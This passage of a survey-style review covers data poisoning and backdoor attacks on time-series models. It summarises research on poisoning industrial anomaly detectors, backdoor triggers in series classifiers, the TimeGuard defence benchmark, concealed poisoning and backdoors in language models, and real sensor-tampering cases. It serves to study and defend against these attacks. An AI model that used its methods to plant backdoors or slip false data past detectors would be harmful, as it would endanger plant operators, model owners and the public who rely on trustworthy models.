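An attacker who controls a plant sensor can influence all of its readings. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this case on detectors that use autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress a sequence of readings and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. The operators periodically retrain the detector on recent data that did not cause an alarm.

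The attacker in this study has full knowledge of the detector and can falsify one sensor. For example, the attacker might report a low water level while a tank is full, so that the controller keeps pumping and the tank overflows. The detector would normally flag this, so the attacker first feeds it a series of false signals, each closer to the planned attack. One method of generating these signals interpolates between the last accepted signal and the attack, taking smaller steps whenever the detector would raise an alarm. The other uses gradients to estimate how a change in the training data would affect the retrained detector.

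Kravchik and colleagues used records from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research, and simulated seven attacks on its tank-level sensors. The table shows how many succeeded and how many false signals the successful ones took:

| Readings per sequence | Interpolation | False signals needed | Gradients | False signals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
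| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

Longer sequences make poisoning harder because each false reading has to fit with more of the readings around it. In this dataset, they lowered the detector's F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40. The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

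Kravchik and colleagues set the alarm threshold at an error of 0.2 for four of the attacks and 0.1 for the other three, so the ranges in the table mix two levels of difficulty. They also found that a threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms in this dataset. The plant could have used this stricter threshold, and some of the successful attacks might then have failed. But the records cover only 11 days. Over months, the plant's normal signals would drift, and a strict threshold could cause many false alarms between retrainings.

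A third defence runs two detectors side by side, and either can raise the alarm. On artificial signals, the interpolation attack needed 8 false signals to defeat a detector with sequences of 2 readings, 5 to defeat one with sequences of 22, and 62 to defeat both at once. This is a large gain from adding a second small model, but Kravchik and colleagues did not test it on the plant's data.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier paper by Kravchik and Shabtai, reports that the same kind of detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the water-plant data. A failed poisoning experiment can rule out only the attacks that the researchers tried, and the later successes suggest that the earlier result reflected weaknesses in the attack methods or the test settings as well as the strength of the detector.

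### When the plant responds

Both studies used recorded data, so the attacker's false readings could not affect how the plant behaved. In a working plant, the controllers would act on the false readings sent to retrain the detector, and other sensors would register the results. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, studied this problem in a simulated chemical plant with 20 controllers.

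In one of their attacks, a sensor overstates the flow out of a tank called the separator for almost three hours. The controller partly closes a valve to compensate, so liquid builds up in the separator. When the sensor reads correctly again, it shows a low flow, and the controller opens the valve. The liquid rushes into the next tank, away from the false sensor, and fills it to an unsafe level. The plant then shuts down, even though the false readings have already stopped.

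Preparing the detector for such an attack is risky for the attacker because it could shut the plant down before the attack begins. The same false readings may or may not cause a shutdown, depending on the state of the plant. In tests of a different attack, earlier poisoning caused shutdowns to occur more often and after smaller changes. The controllers' reactions also caused abrupt changes in other signals, which could set off the detector.

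The researchers needed two more models to deal with this, one to predict how the other signals would respond to each false reading and one to estimate the chance of a shutdown. They injected poison only when that chance was below a limit, typically 40 per cent, and began the main attack only when it was above 80 per cent. They trained both models on many runs of the simulator, which an outsider attacking a real plant could rarely do. Results from recorded data therefore probably make this kind of poisoning look easier than it is.

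### Planning several updates ahead

An attacker needs no long-term plan against a running average with a fixed window, because sending the highest acceptable reading every time gives the fastest progress both immediately and over the whole attack. Planning becomes valuable if large changes carry a heavy penalty and their benefits arrive later.

Zhang and colleagues, who in 2019 treated the poisoning of a stream as a control problem, measured this benefit. In their simplest experiment, a learner estimates the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres are −1 and 1, the learner starts at −2 and 2, and the attacker wants −3 and 3. The attacker's cost counts both the distance of the estimates from this target and the size of the changes to the data. Over 500 steps, the total costs, with later steps counting for less, were:

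| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Knowing all future data | 1,256 |

Each data point moves the estimates only slightly, so the greedy attacker gains little immediate benefit from large changes and makes only small ones. The planning attacker makes large changes at the start, then smaller ones to hold the estimates near the target. An attacker that knew the future data did less than 1 per cent better than the planning attacker. In tests on ten real datasets, the greedy attack was again only slightly better than no attack, while planning attacks that looked far enough ahead did nearly as well as one that knew the future data.

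Wang and Chaudhuri likewise found that attacks designed for a stream did significantly better than attacks that ignored the order of the data. Defenders may find a planned attack easiest to notice in its early phase, when the changes are largest.

### Harmless updates that prepare a collapse

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that hides its early phase. Many updates leave the model's accuracy almost unchanged but make it fail after one later update.

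A neural network usually learns from a batch of data by moving its weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $\beta$ the step size, $L_{batch}$ the error on the new batch and $L_{test}$ the error on other data. One update changes the second error by approximately

$$\Delta L_{test} \approx -\beta\, \nabla L_{test}(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla L_{batch}(\theta)$$

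The gradient of the loss on a training batch normally points in a similar direction to the gradient on other data, so learning from the batch also reduces the error on other data. The attacker uses the earlier updates to steer the weights to a point where the two gradients are opposed. Training on the next batch then makes the model worse on other data, even if that batch is clean.

The most striking result comes from a simulation of federated learning with a model that classifies small photographs. After 1,000 preparatory updates, the model's accuracy was still 82 per cent, but a single clean batch then reduced it to 28 per cent. A poisoned batch without preparation reduced accuracy only from 83 to 72 per cent. The attacker altered the model updates that participants send to the server, which gives much more control than altering data.

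When the attacker could alter only the photographs, the final batch reduced accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points, compared with 1 to 3 points for a poisoned batch without preparation. Pang and colleagues also report a drop of 12 points, but they increased the learner's momentum to get it, and a data supplier would not control that training setting. In most of these tests the attacker altered every photograph during the preparation. When the attacker altered only 10 per cent, the drop was 2 to 6 points.

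Limiting the size of each update reduced the effect of the poisoning. In the federated simulation, accuracy after the final batch was between 21 and 34 per cent with a loose limit of 10, and between 77 and 83 per cent with a limit of 0.1. But the limit also applies to legitimate updates, and Pang and colleagues found that it slowed normal training.

None of these experiments involved an attack on a forecaster. Accumulative poisoning could work on neural forecasters, since they also learn by gradient steps, but a nightly refit usually takes many steps over a long record, so a single new day of data would have less influence than the final batch had on the photograph classifier. If the operators refit from scratch each time, the weights would carry nothing over from one refit to the next, and the attacker would have to rely on false readings that remain in the record.

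Gradual poisoning needs fewer assumptions, because a slow false rise in the readings can pass a robust filter and enter a forecaster's training data. If the operators do not check new readings, the rise does not have to be slow.

### The cost of waiting, checking and going back

A detector can compare its moving average with a fixed reference. In the example with the meter, suppose the operators verify that 100 is the normal level and the detector raises an alarm whenever its average differs from 100 by more than 20. The attacker can then raise the average only to 120 and the readings only to 130 without causing an alarm. But a cold winter that moves the average above 120 would also cause an alarm, and someone would have to verify the new level. If the operators copy the current average into the reference without verifying it, the attacker can raise the average again from there.

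Waiting before learning from new readings gives the operators time to investigate. In the example, if the detector waits 24 hours, the attack takes about 150 readings instead of 40, but the fastest real rise the detector can follow drops from 1 to 0.29 per reading. The delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to get independent evidence, such as readings from a second meter, because the suspicious readings will look just as plausible a day later.

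Restoring an earlier version of the model undoes the damage if the operators know when the attack began. It also discards everything the model has learned from genuine data since then. If they restore a detector because of false alarms that were caused by a real change in the data, the older version will be even more out of date and will raise more of them. With accumulative poisoning, the version saved just before the collapse has normal accuracy but is already vulnerable. The operators would have to restore a version from before the preparation began, and they could not identify that point from a record of the model's accuracy.

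## Direct comparisons with static classifiers

Forecasters and streaming detectors differ from image classifiers in several ways, so a successful attack on one of them does not show which difference mattered. A model that assigns one label to a whole series allows a simpler test. A heartbeat classifier, for example, learns from separate recordings and chooses from a fixed list of labels, much as a photograph classifier does, but its inputs run along one dimension, time, instead of two. If an image backdoor fails on such a model, the failure cannot be due to overlapping examples or continuous outputs, because the model has neither.

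### Image backdoors in series classifiers

Chen and colleagues note that researchers started by attacking time-series classifiers because classifying a series resembles classifying an image. According to Xiang and colleagues, the first such attack, BackTransfer, inserted triangular waves into the series and changed their labels.

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, used one method on photographs, brain scans and heartbeats. Their attacker alters a publicly shared model that other people adapt to their own tasks. The trigger is a small mask on an image or a short wave in a heartbeat recording. In their example, the wave makes the model label an abnormal beat as normal. They report clean accuracy of 98.4 per cent on images and 97.2 per cent on heartbeats. The basic idea therefore needed little change to work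 on heartbeats as well as images, although an attacker who can rewrite a model has much more power than one who can only alter data.

*Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022) later reported that most existing backdoor techniques fail on time-series classifiers. Its own attack, TimeTrojan, finds the time steps that most affect the classifier, then improves the trigger's shape by trial and selection. In most tests on six classifiers and six datasets, the classifier gave every triggered series the attacker's label. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) found a similar gap between simple and tailored triggers. On one heartbeat dataset, a fixed trigger succeeded 56 per cent of the time, a patch of noise 76 per cent, and a trigger that a neural network generated for each series 100 per cent.

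Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, offer an explanation for the gap. To imitate the patches in image attacks, they replaced a segment of each poisoned series with random noise. Their attacker controls the training and wants the model to give each series a randomly chosen wrong label, so every label needs its own patch. The table gives the results, in per cent, for hand gestures recorded by a motion sensor. FreqBack is their own attack.

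| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with noise patch | Success of noise patch | Success of FreqBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (BiRNN) | 86.4 | 61.4 | 28.4 | 95.5 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 71.6 | 44.3 | 15.9 | 73.9 |
| Convolutional (CNN) | 75.0 | 58.0 | 98.9 | 94.3 |
| Convolutional (TCN) | 86.4 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 94.3 |
| Convolution with attention | 73.9 | 60.2 | 23.9 | 97.7 |

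The noise patch worked almost perfectly on the ordinary convolutional network, a type of model also common for images. Its success rate on that network was 100 per cent on two other datasets, but only 66 per cent on artificial data. The patch did badly on both recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time, and on the convolutional network with attention. So the failure of image-style triggers depends at least partly on the model, not just on the order in the data.

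Huang and colleagues looked for the cause by adding waves of different frequencies to the inputs and measuring how much each one increased the classifier's error, a method taken from research on images. Recurrent networks reacted mostly to slow waves, and the other models more to fast ones. The noise patch contained mainly medium frequencies, which a recurrent network largely ignores. This does not obviously explain the patch's poor result on the model with attention. FreqBack shapes its trigger to the frequencies that affect the target model. Its success rate averaged above 90 per cent over five models and eight datasets, and clean accuracy fell by less than 3 per cent.

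Small datasets may also have made the simple triggers less effective. Three had only 220 to 352 training series. On one of them, the noise patch succeeded on 79 per cent of the training series but 63 per cent of new ones, so the models had partly memorised the poisoned examples. FreqBack succeeded on 97 per cent of the training series and 94 per cent of new ones.

Tailoring a trigger can be slow. On the gesture data, TimeTrojan took 34 hours to make its triggers, while FreqBack took 19 seconds. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for the victim's training data by building a substitute dataset from an unrelated one.

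Huang and colleagues also tested defences from image research, including Neural Cleanse. For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to every input. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. The method identified FreqBack's target label in only three of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and after the repair the attack still succeeded between 69 and 100 per cent of the time. But Neural Cleanse looks for one trigger per label, and FreqBack makes a new trigger for each series, so the defence might also have failed against a similar attack on images.

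### Thirteen defences on a forecaster

*TimeGuard*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, is the most direct test of whether methods for classifiers work on forecasters. It tests 13 adapted backdoor defences on three forecasters and three datasets, covering road traffic, weather and an electricity transformer. Ten of the defences act before, during or after training, and three inspect live inputs. The paper uses the same window lengths and poisoning rates as BackTime's tests.

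Defences that examine every possible label don't work when the output is a series of numbers, so the researchers left them out. Other defences needed artificial labels. Spectral, for example, compares images that share a label, so the researchers grouped similar windows and used the groups as labels. A poor result could therefore reflect a clumsy adaptation as well as a real difference between forecasting and classification.

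The table shows BackTime's results on the 358 traffic sensors in the PEMS03 dataset, averaged over the three forecasters. A defender wants a low clean error and a high triggered error, because a high triggered error means the forecasts stay far from the attacker's target. A score of 0.5 means no overall benefit.

| Defence | What it does | Needs clean data | Clean error | Triggered error | Score |
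|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 17.6 | 14.2 | |
| Spectral | Removes windows with unusual internal features | No | 18.7 | 15.2 | 0.539 |
| TED | Removes windows whose nearest neighbours change oddly inside the model | Yes | 18.6 | 14.0 | 0.495 |
| TED++ | Refines TED | Yes | 18.6 | 14.5 | 0.513 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on clean windows | Yes | 18.9 | 18.2 | 0.594 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes units that clean data rarely activate, then fine-tunes | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 | 0.623 |
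| NAD | Fine-tunes the model to imitate a cleaner copy | Yes | 18.6 | 18.2 | 0.600 |
| IMS | Searches for trigger-like changes and switches off parts of the model | Yes | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.509 |
| ABL | Finds windows the model learns too easily and unlearns them | No | 18.8 | 14.5 | 0.509 |
| PDB | Plants a defensive backdoor to override the attacker's | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.639 |
| ESTI | Separates suspicious windows by their training error | Yes | 19.2 | 15.9 | 0.532 |
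| TimeGuard | Decides separately for each channel which windows to trust | No | 18.0 | 39.3 | 0.808 |

### Why triggered error needs a second number

A defence can raise the triggered error simply by making the forecaster worse, because forecasts that are wrong everywhere will usually miss the attacker's target too. With a fixed random trigger instead of BackTime, ABL raised the triggered error from 17.8 to 19.1, but it also raised the clean error from 17.6 to 19.6.

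The score combines the two errors. Let $P_0$ and $C_0$ be the triggered and clean errors without a defence, and P and C the errors with one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1 + \max\left(0,\, 1 - P_0/P\right) - \max\left(0,\, 1 - C_0/C\right)}{2}$$

For TimeGuard against BackTime, the term for triggered error is 1 − 14.2/39.3, or 0.64, and the term for clean error is 1 − 17.6/18.0, or about 0.02. The score is (1 + 0.64 − 0.02)/2 = 0.81. For ABL against the random trigger, the score is 0.493, just below the 0.5 that indicates no benefit.

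A high score does not prove that the forecasts are accurate when the trigger is present, because the triggered error measures distance from the attacker's target, not from the actual values. As a rough reference, BackTime's paper reports that a FEDformer trained on clean traffic data was 39.9 from the attacker's target. TimeGuard brought a poisoned FEDformer to 41.2, so it seems to have removed nearly all of BackTime's effect. With the random trigger, the distance was 100.4. The defended model may have been making large errors of a new kind, which would count as success under this score. Such errors might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to do damage.

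### Poisoned channels among clean ones

BackTime alters about 107 of the 358 sensors. Spectral, TED and TED++ assess each window as a whole, so the unaltered sensors dominate the result. IMS has a related problem, because it searches for the trigger across all channels and finds a faint, smeared version of it. *TimeGuard* calls this signal dilution.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from TimeGuard. When the researchers made it accept or reject whole windows instead of single channels, its score against BackTime fell from 0.808 to 0.507. Spectral did no better against the fixed random trigger, scoring 0.502, which helps to rule out the explanation that it failed because BackTime's trigger differs from one window to the next. Defences that look inside the model can also fail on images when the trigger differs between images.

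If dilution alone explained the filters' poor results, they should recover when the attacker poisons every channel. The researchers tested only PDB and TimeGuard against that attack, with scores of 0.690 and 0.748.

### Poisoned windows that look clean during training

The defenses ABL and ESTI rely on how quickly image classifiers learn backdoors. A rule that links one patch to one label is often easier to learn than the difference between cats and dogs, so the error on poisoned images falls unusually fast. A defender can pick out those images early in training and stop the model from learning from them.

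When FEDformer was trained on poisoned weather data, the gap between its error on poisoned windows and its error on clean ones nearly closed within the first few passes through the data. ABL and ESTI had an average score of 0.497 across the two attacks on traffic data.

*TimeGuard* suggests two reasons. The first is that a forecaster can approach the target pattern gradually, as it approaches any other future, whereas a classifier either gives the attacker's label or does not. The second is that the windows overlap. Of the 34 windows that one set of BackTime's false values touches, only one has the complete trigger in its history and the complete target pattern in its future. Many of the others contain a fragment that is hard for the model to predict. A defender looking for windows with low error would miss these, and they blur the boundary between poisoned and clean data. The experiment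 did not separate the two causes, though cutting windows that do not overlap could have done so.

### Detectors for live inputs

The three remaining defences try to recognise a triggered input when it reaches the trained model. STRIP mixes the input with clean windows and checks whether the forecast stays suspiciously constant. TeCo damages the input in several ways, for example by adding noise or smoothing it, and compares the effects. IBD-PSC changes some of the model's internal settings and looks for forecasts that barely move. The table gives the chance that each detector ranks a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

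| Detector | Traffic, random trigger | Traffic, BackTime | Weather, random trigger | Weather, BackTime | Transformer, random trigger | Transformer, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.497 | 0.490 | 0.477 |
| TeCo | 0.563 | 0.478 | 0.581 | 0.547 | 0.614 | 0.524 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.364 | 0.486 | 0.317 | 0.390 | 0.378 | 0.486 |

Most of the results for BackTime are close to guessing, but some of the figures for the random trigger are far below 0.5, which means the detector picked up a real difference but ranked the inputs in the wrong order. For TimesNet on weather data, STRIP's figure was 0.171, so a defender who reversed its ranking would have been right 83 per cent of the time. The triggered forecasts must have varied more than the clean ones, the opposite of the pattern STRIP relies on with images. The defender would have to know in advance when to reverse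 the ranking, though, because STRIP averaged 0.589 over the three forecasters with a version of FreqBack's trigger on the same weather data, which is already above 0.5.

The researchers also consider the detectors too slow for live use. STRIP increased the time for 200 traffic forecasts from 2.5 to 278 seconds, or about 1.4 seconds per forecast. A grid operator who forecasts demand hourly could easily wait that long, and the detectors' poor accuracy is a more serious obstacle than their speed.

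### Defences that need clean data

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and PDB all reduced BackTime's effect and did fairly well on weather data, with scores between 0.720 and 0.827. Some methods for classifiers therefore work at least partly on forecasters. All four use data that the defender knows to be clean, but clean data help only if a method can use them to make a correction. TED, TED++, IMS and ESTI also use clean data, yet they helped little or not at all against BackTime on traffic data.

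The fine-tuning used 5 per cent of the training windows, but the defender may have to verify a much larger share of the readings. With photographs, the defender would check 5 per cent of the photographs. Here, each window has 24 steps, and most readings appear in 24 windows. The defender has to verify about 5 per cent of the readings if the clean windows come from one continuous stretch, but $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or about 71 per cent, if they come from random places in the record.

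The researchers also helped PDB by giving it the length of the attacker's trigger. They call this unrealistic and report that PDB performs much worse without it. Defending against a stronger attack requires more clean data. When Xiang and colleagues tested defences against BadTime, only fine-tuning on half of the training data removed the backdoor almost entirely.

### How TimeGuard selects its data

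TimeGuard assumes no clean data. It treats each channel of each window as a separate training example and gives it a switch $m_{t,c}$, which is 1 if the defender currently trusts channel c of the window at time t and 0 otherwise. If $\ell_{t,c}$ is the forecast error for that channel and window, the model learns by minimising

$$\frac{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}\,\ell_{t,c}}{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}}$$

A false reading from one sensor therefore does not force the defender to discard the other 357.

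The first trusted examples must rank among the best 20 per cent on each of two filters. If the filters were unrelated, about 4 per cent of the examples would pass both. The first uses a second model trained to reconstruct the history from the future. The attacker has taught the forecaster that the trigger leads to the target pattern, but the reverse does not have to hold, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct. The second filter measures how closely each window resembles its nearest neighbours in the same channel, giving most weight to the steps around the start of the forecast. Poisoned windows tend to resemble one another because they contain similar triggers and patterns.

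After ten passes through this small set, TimeGuard gradually expands it to half the data. It adds the windows with the lowest error, but only from among those that differ enough from their neighbours, because selecting on low error alone would readmit poisoned windows.

A theorem supports the search for similar windows. It replaces the forecaster with a simpler method that averages the outcomes of past windows, giving more weight to those that resemble the current one. Let $\hat y$ be the forecast for a triggered input, T the attacker's target for it, and $\sigma$ the typical distance between that input and the poisoned training inputs. Then

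$$\lVert \hat y - T \rVert \;\le\; \frac{N_b\, M\, \varepsilon}{N_p\, e^{-\gamma \sigma^2}} + L\,\sigma$$

where $N_p$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of poisoned and other windows. M is the largest distance between the target and the outcome of any other window, and $\varepsilon$ is the greatest similarity between the triggered input and any of those windows. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and L limits how quickly the target changes with the input. Both terms shrink as $\sigma$ does, so a backdoor works well if the poisoned inputs are close together. But this is only an upper limit on the attacker's error. It does not prove that a backdoor with more varied inputs would fail.

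### TimeGuard's results

TimeGuard had the highest score on all three datasets. Against BackTime, it beat PDB by 0.808 to 0.639 on traffic, by 0.874 to 0.827 on weather, and by only 0.652 to 0.648 on the transformer data. Training took 58 per cent longer than usual. When the data contained no poison, the clean error on traffic rose only from 17.6 to 17.9, so an operator could use TimeGuard as a precaution.

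The team that designed TimeGuard also adapted its competitors, invented the score and ran all the tests, so the ranking needs an independent check. One of the published results looks wrong. With BadTime's trigger in the training data, the paper reports scores of 0.847 for TimeGuard and 0.715 for PDB. Applying the paper's formula to the errors printed beside those scores gives the same result for PDB but only about 0.73 for TimeGuard. The two defences kept the forecasts almost equally far from the target, at 38.1 and 37.9.

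The researchers also tried to defeat TimeGuard with a version of BackTime that makes poisoned windows more varied and easier to reconstruct backwards. TimeGuard's score fell from 0.808 to 0.744, which suggests that an attacker gains only a little from knowing about the defence. They acknowledge a harder case, in which the trigger and target pattern resemble common shapes in the clean data, such as a steady rise. A filter would then have to discard many genuine windows or keep some poisoned ones.

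### Recommenders and language models

Some models learn from many separate sequences of ordered data. A next-item recommender, for example, predicts a customer's next click from their earlier ones. An attacker could open fake accounts and click on products in a chosen order. Each false click could affect several training examples from the same account, because the model first learns to predict it and then uses it to predict later clicks. It would not enter the examples from any other account, and the shop could remove it completely by deleting the account.

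Language models have the same structure as autoregressive time-series models, on a larger scale. They predict each word, or piece of a word, from the preceding text, so a word is the prediction target once and then part of the input for many later predictions. But a false sentence in one document does not become part of the next document, so an inspector can count poisoned documents much like poisoned photographs.

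In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 sentences to 67,439 training examples for a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They wanted the model to label any review that mentioned a particular James Bond film as positive. When the added sentences contained the film's title, the model labelled every negative test review containing the title as positive. When the added sentences shared no word fragments with the title, which makes them much harder to find, it labelled 49 per cent of those reviews as positive. Accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

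They also attacked a small language model that was trained on about 50,000 online comments. When they added 150 poisoned examples that never mentioned the iPhone to the training data, nearly 20 per cent of the text the model generated about the phone was negative.

An attacker writing such sentences faces the same nested problem as the company owner who wants to steer an autoregressive model. Wallace and colleagues approximate the training with a single gradient step, a shortcut they took from attacks on image models. For text, they mainly changed the search, because an attacker can raise a pixel slightly but has to replace a word with a different word. Time series are closer to images in this respect, since an attacker can also raise a meter reading slightly.

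In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, making them produce gibberish when they encountered a trigger. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but about the same number of documents was enough to backdoor it, even though they made up a much smaller share of its data. The backdoor experiments on forecasters set the amount of poisoned data as a share of the time series, usually 1 to 10 per cent, so they do not show whether a fixed number of poisoned segments would be enough however long the series was.

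### Is this a separate branch?

Time order is only one of several properties that distinguish forecasters from image classifiers, and each of these properties also occurs elsewhere:

| Property | What it changes | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Order within an example | The timing and frequency of a trigger matter, and neighbouring values can expose a false one | Text, sound, click histories |
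| Overlapping examples | One false value enters many examples, and its effects in them must be consistent | Overlapping tiles cut from one satellite image |
| Continuous outputs | A defender has no list of labels to search, and an attack can partly succeed | Any model that predicts a number, such as a house price |
| Many channels | An attacker can hide in a few of them | Any large table of measurements |
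| Feedback | False data or wrong outputs change the data that arrive later | Recommenders, whose suggestions affect what people click on |

In attack design, there is a strong case for treating time-series poisoning as ordinary poisoning with extra constraints on what the attacker can change, rather than as a separate branch. Backdoors, gradient methods and nested optimisation all came from work on other kinds of data. In the 2019 attack on autoregressive weights, only one of the three factors in the calculation is specific to time series. A fixed random trigger in the style of BadNets achieved most of BackTime's average effect on traffic data.

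TimeGuard's tests partly support this view. Removing its backward-running model, the part that depends most directly on the direction of time, lowered the score against BackTime only from 0.808 to 0.796, whereas removing the separate treatment of channels made the defence useless. For these attacks, the main obstacle to a defender was the number of channels, which is unrelated to temporal order.

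Overlap between windows is the best argument for treating sequential models differently from static classifiers, because it changes what the standard quantities mean. A defender who deletes a poisoned window, unlike one who deletes a poisoned photograph, may leave the same false reading in 23 others. Corrupting 1 per cent of the readings can spoil a quarter of the rows for an autoregressive model of order 24. An attack that makes contradictory changes to neighbouring windows may be impossible on a stored record, because the windows share readings. Someone who applied methods for photographs without accounting for the overlap could seriously underestimate or overestimate an attack.

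Because readings depend on one another, a defender can also predict what each value should have been, which isn't possible with a collection of unrelated photographs. In a working plant, a false reading can move the equipment, so an attacker has to predict a physical response that no image attack involves. These differences justify separate threat models, budgets and tests, even though most of the underlying methods are general.

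A controlled experiment could measure how much each property matters by running the same defences on one poisoned traffic record and changing one property at a time. It could vary whether the windows overlap, whether the record has one channel or many, and whether the model forecasts numbers or labels such as "rising" and "falling". *TimeGuard* varies the share of poisoned channels but keeps the windows overlapping and the outputs continuous, so its comparison with image classifiers changes several properties at once.

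## Recorded cases of tampering with measurements

People have tampered with working sensors for money and to improve official statistics. Courts in the United States and China have convicted some of them, and French police opened an investigation into another suspected case in 2026. In each case the benefit came directly from the measurements, not through a trained model. The cases are therefore evidence of how someone can get false values into a series, which is only the first step in attacking a forecasting model.

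### Rain gauges and drought insurance

Between July 2016 and June 2017, a group in southeastern Colorado blocked or damaged rain gauges so that they recorded less rain than fell. Some of the gauges belonged to the federal weather agency, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado, 2024). Two farmers pleaded guilty to taking part and were sentenced to prison, one for two months and the other for six. They agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution in the criminal case and $3.5 million to settle civil claims. In the civil settlement, they admitted nothing beyond their guilty pleas.

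They gained less than that total. The Colorado Sun, a news site, used court filings and interviews to report that they collected about $3 million in false insurance payouts, all by the end of June 2017.

The insurance pays out when recorded rainfall is low, regardless of how much grass grows. The government divides the region into squares 17 miles on a side, each with at least four reliable weather stations. A farmer chooses two months and a threshold, such as 80 per cent of the long-term average, and the policy pays if recorded rainfall is at or below it. Cover worth $2,000 costs the farmer about $100 after the government's subsidy. If the rainfall figure were a simple average of four gauges with the same normal rainfall, one gauge that recorded nothing would reduce a normal season to 75 per cent of the average and trigger the payment. The official index may weight the stations differently,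 but tampering with a few gauges could still bring in a lot of money.

A blocked gauge records zero, which is an ordinary reading in a county that gets 16 to 17 inches of precipitation a year. A range check would accept it, and a robust filter would often predict another zero. Weather staff noticed storms gathering over gauges that recorded no rain. Technicians also kept finding damage, and had filed more than a dozen repair tickets by the end of April 2017. Even so, the regional director told the Sun that it had not occurred to her staff that people were responsible. Crop-insurance investigators had also seen warning signs. They contacted the weather service in early 2017, and the two agencies compared what they knew.

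A former farmhand later claimed that the scheme went back to at least 2010, and perhaps to 2001. He had helped with the tampering, had extorted money from one of the farmers and stood to receive a share of any settlement. Prosecutors looked into other years, but legal time limits constrained them, so the longer history remains unproved.

### Two warm evenings in Paris

In the Paris case, tampering is suspected but not proven. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, formerly settled bets on the city's highest daily temperature using readings from an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to the national weather service, Météo-France. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the readings jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, each time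 setting the day's high. On 15 April the readings reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes.

Traders bet roughly $1.4 million on the two days combined. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, describes winnings of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) gives a stake of $119 and a profit of $21,398 for the second day, which imply market odds of about 1 in 180. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet, and the trader later deleted the account. News reports disagree about whether the bet was on 22 °C or against 18 °C, but either bet would have won.

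This evidence doesn't prove that the trader tampered with the sensor, because someone who makes many long-shot bets will occasionally win one. Investigators in Colorado also had to be careful not to accuse innocent growers, because anyone insured in an affected square might have profited from the false drought without knowing about the tampering.

A very short error can decide a bet on the day's high temperature. A sensor that reads 4 degrees too high for half an hour raises the day's average by less than 0.1 degree, but on 15 April the recorded high rose by 3.1 degrees. The Colorado insurance depended on total rainfall over two months, so a single false reading would have made almost no difference.

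After its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, Météo-France filed a police complaint. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still described the tampering as alleged in mid-May, and no arrest, charge or verdict seems to have been publicly announced by early December. Lellouche (2026) reported in *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information* that in July France ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. The order was part of a wider campaign against betting on such sites and doesn't show what happened to the sensor.

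### What the neighbouring stations showed

The airport's readings alone could not show whether the jumps were real. A rise of 5 degrees in 12 minutes on a cooling evening is unusual but possible. MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging* quotes Sébastien Brana, who runs the forum of the French weather association Infoclimat. Brana said that a storm can cause sudden temperature changes at sundown, but that the weather that evening did not fit. He said forum members at first suspected a faulty sensor. They changed their minds when the temperature jumped again.

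Later readings from the same station could not have separated an additive outlier from real weather, because a brief gust of warm air might also be gone within minutes. Nearby stations give evidence about the same moment. Let $x_t$ be the temperature at the airport and $n_{j,t}$ the temperature at the j-th of k nearby stations. The useful quantity is the gap

$$d_t = x_t - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} n_{j,t}$$

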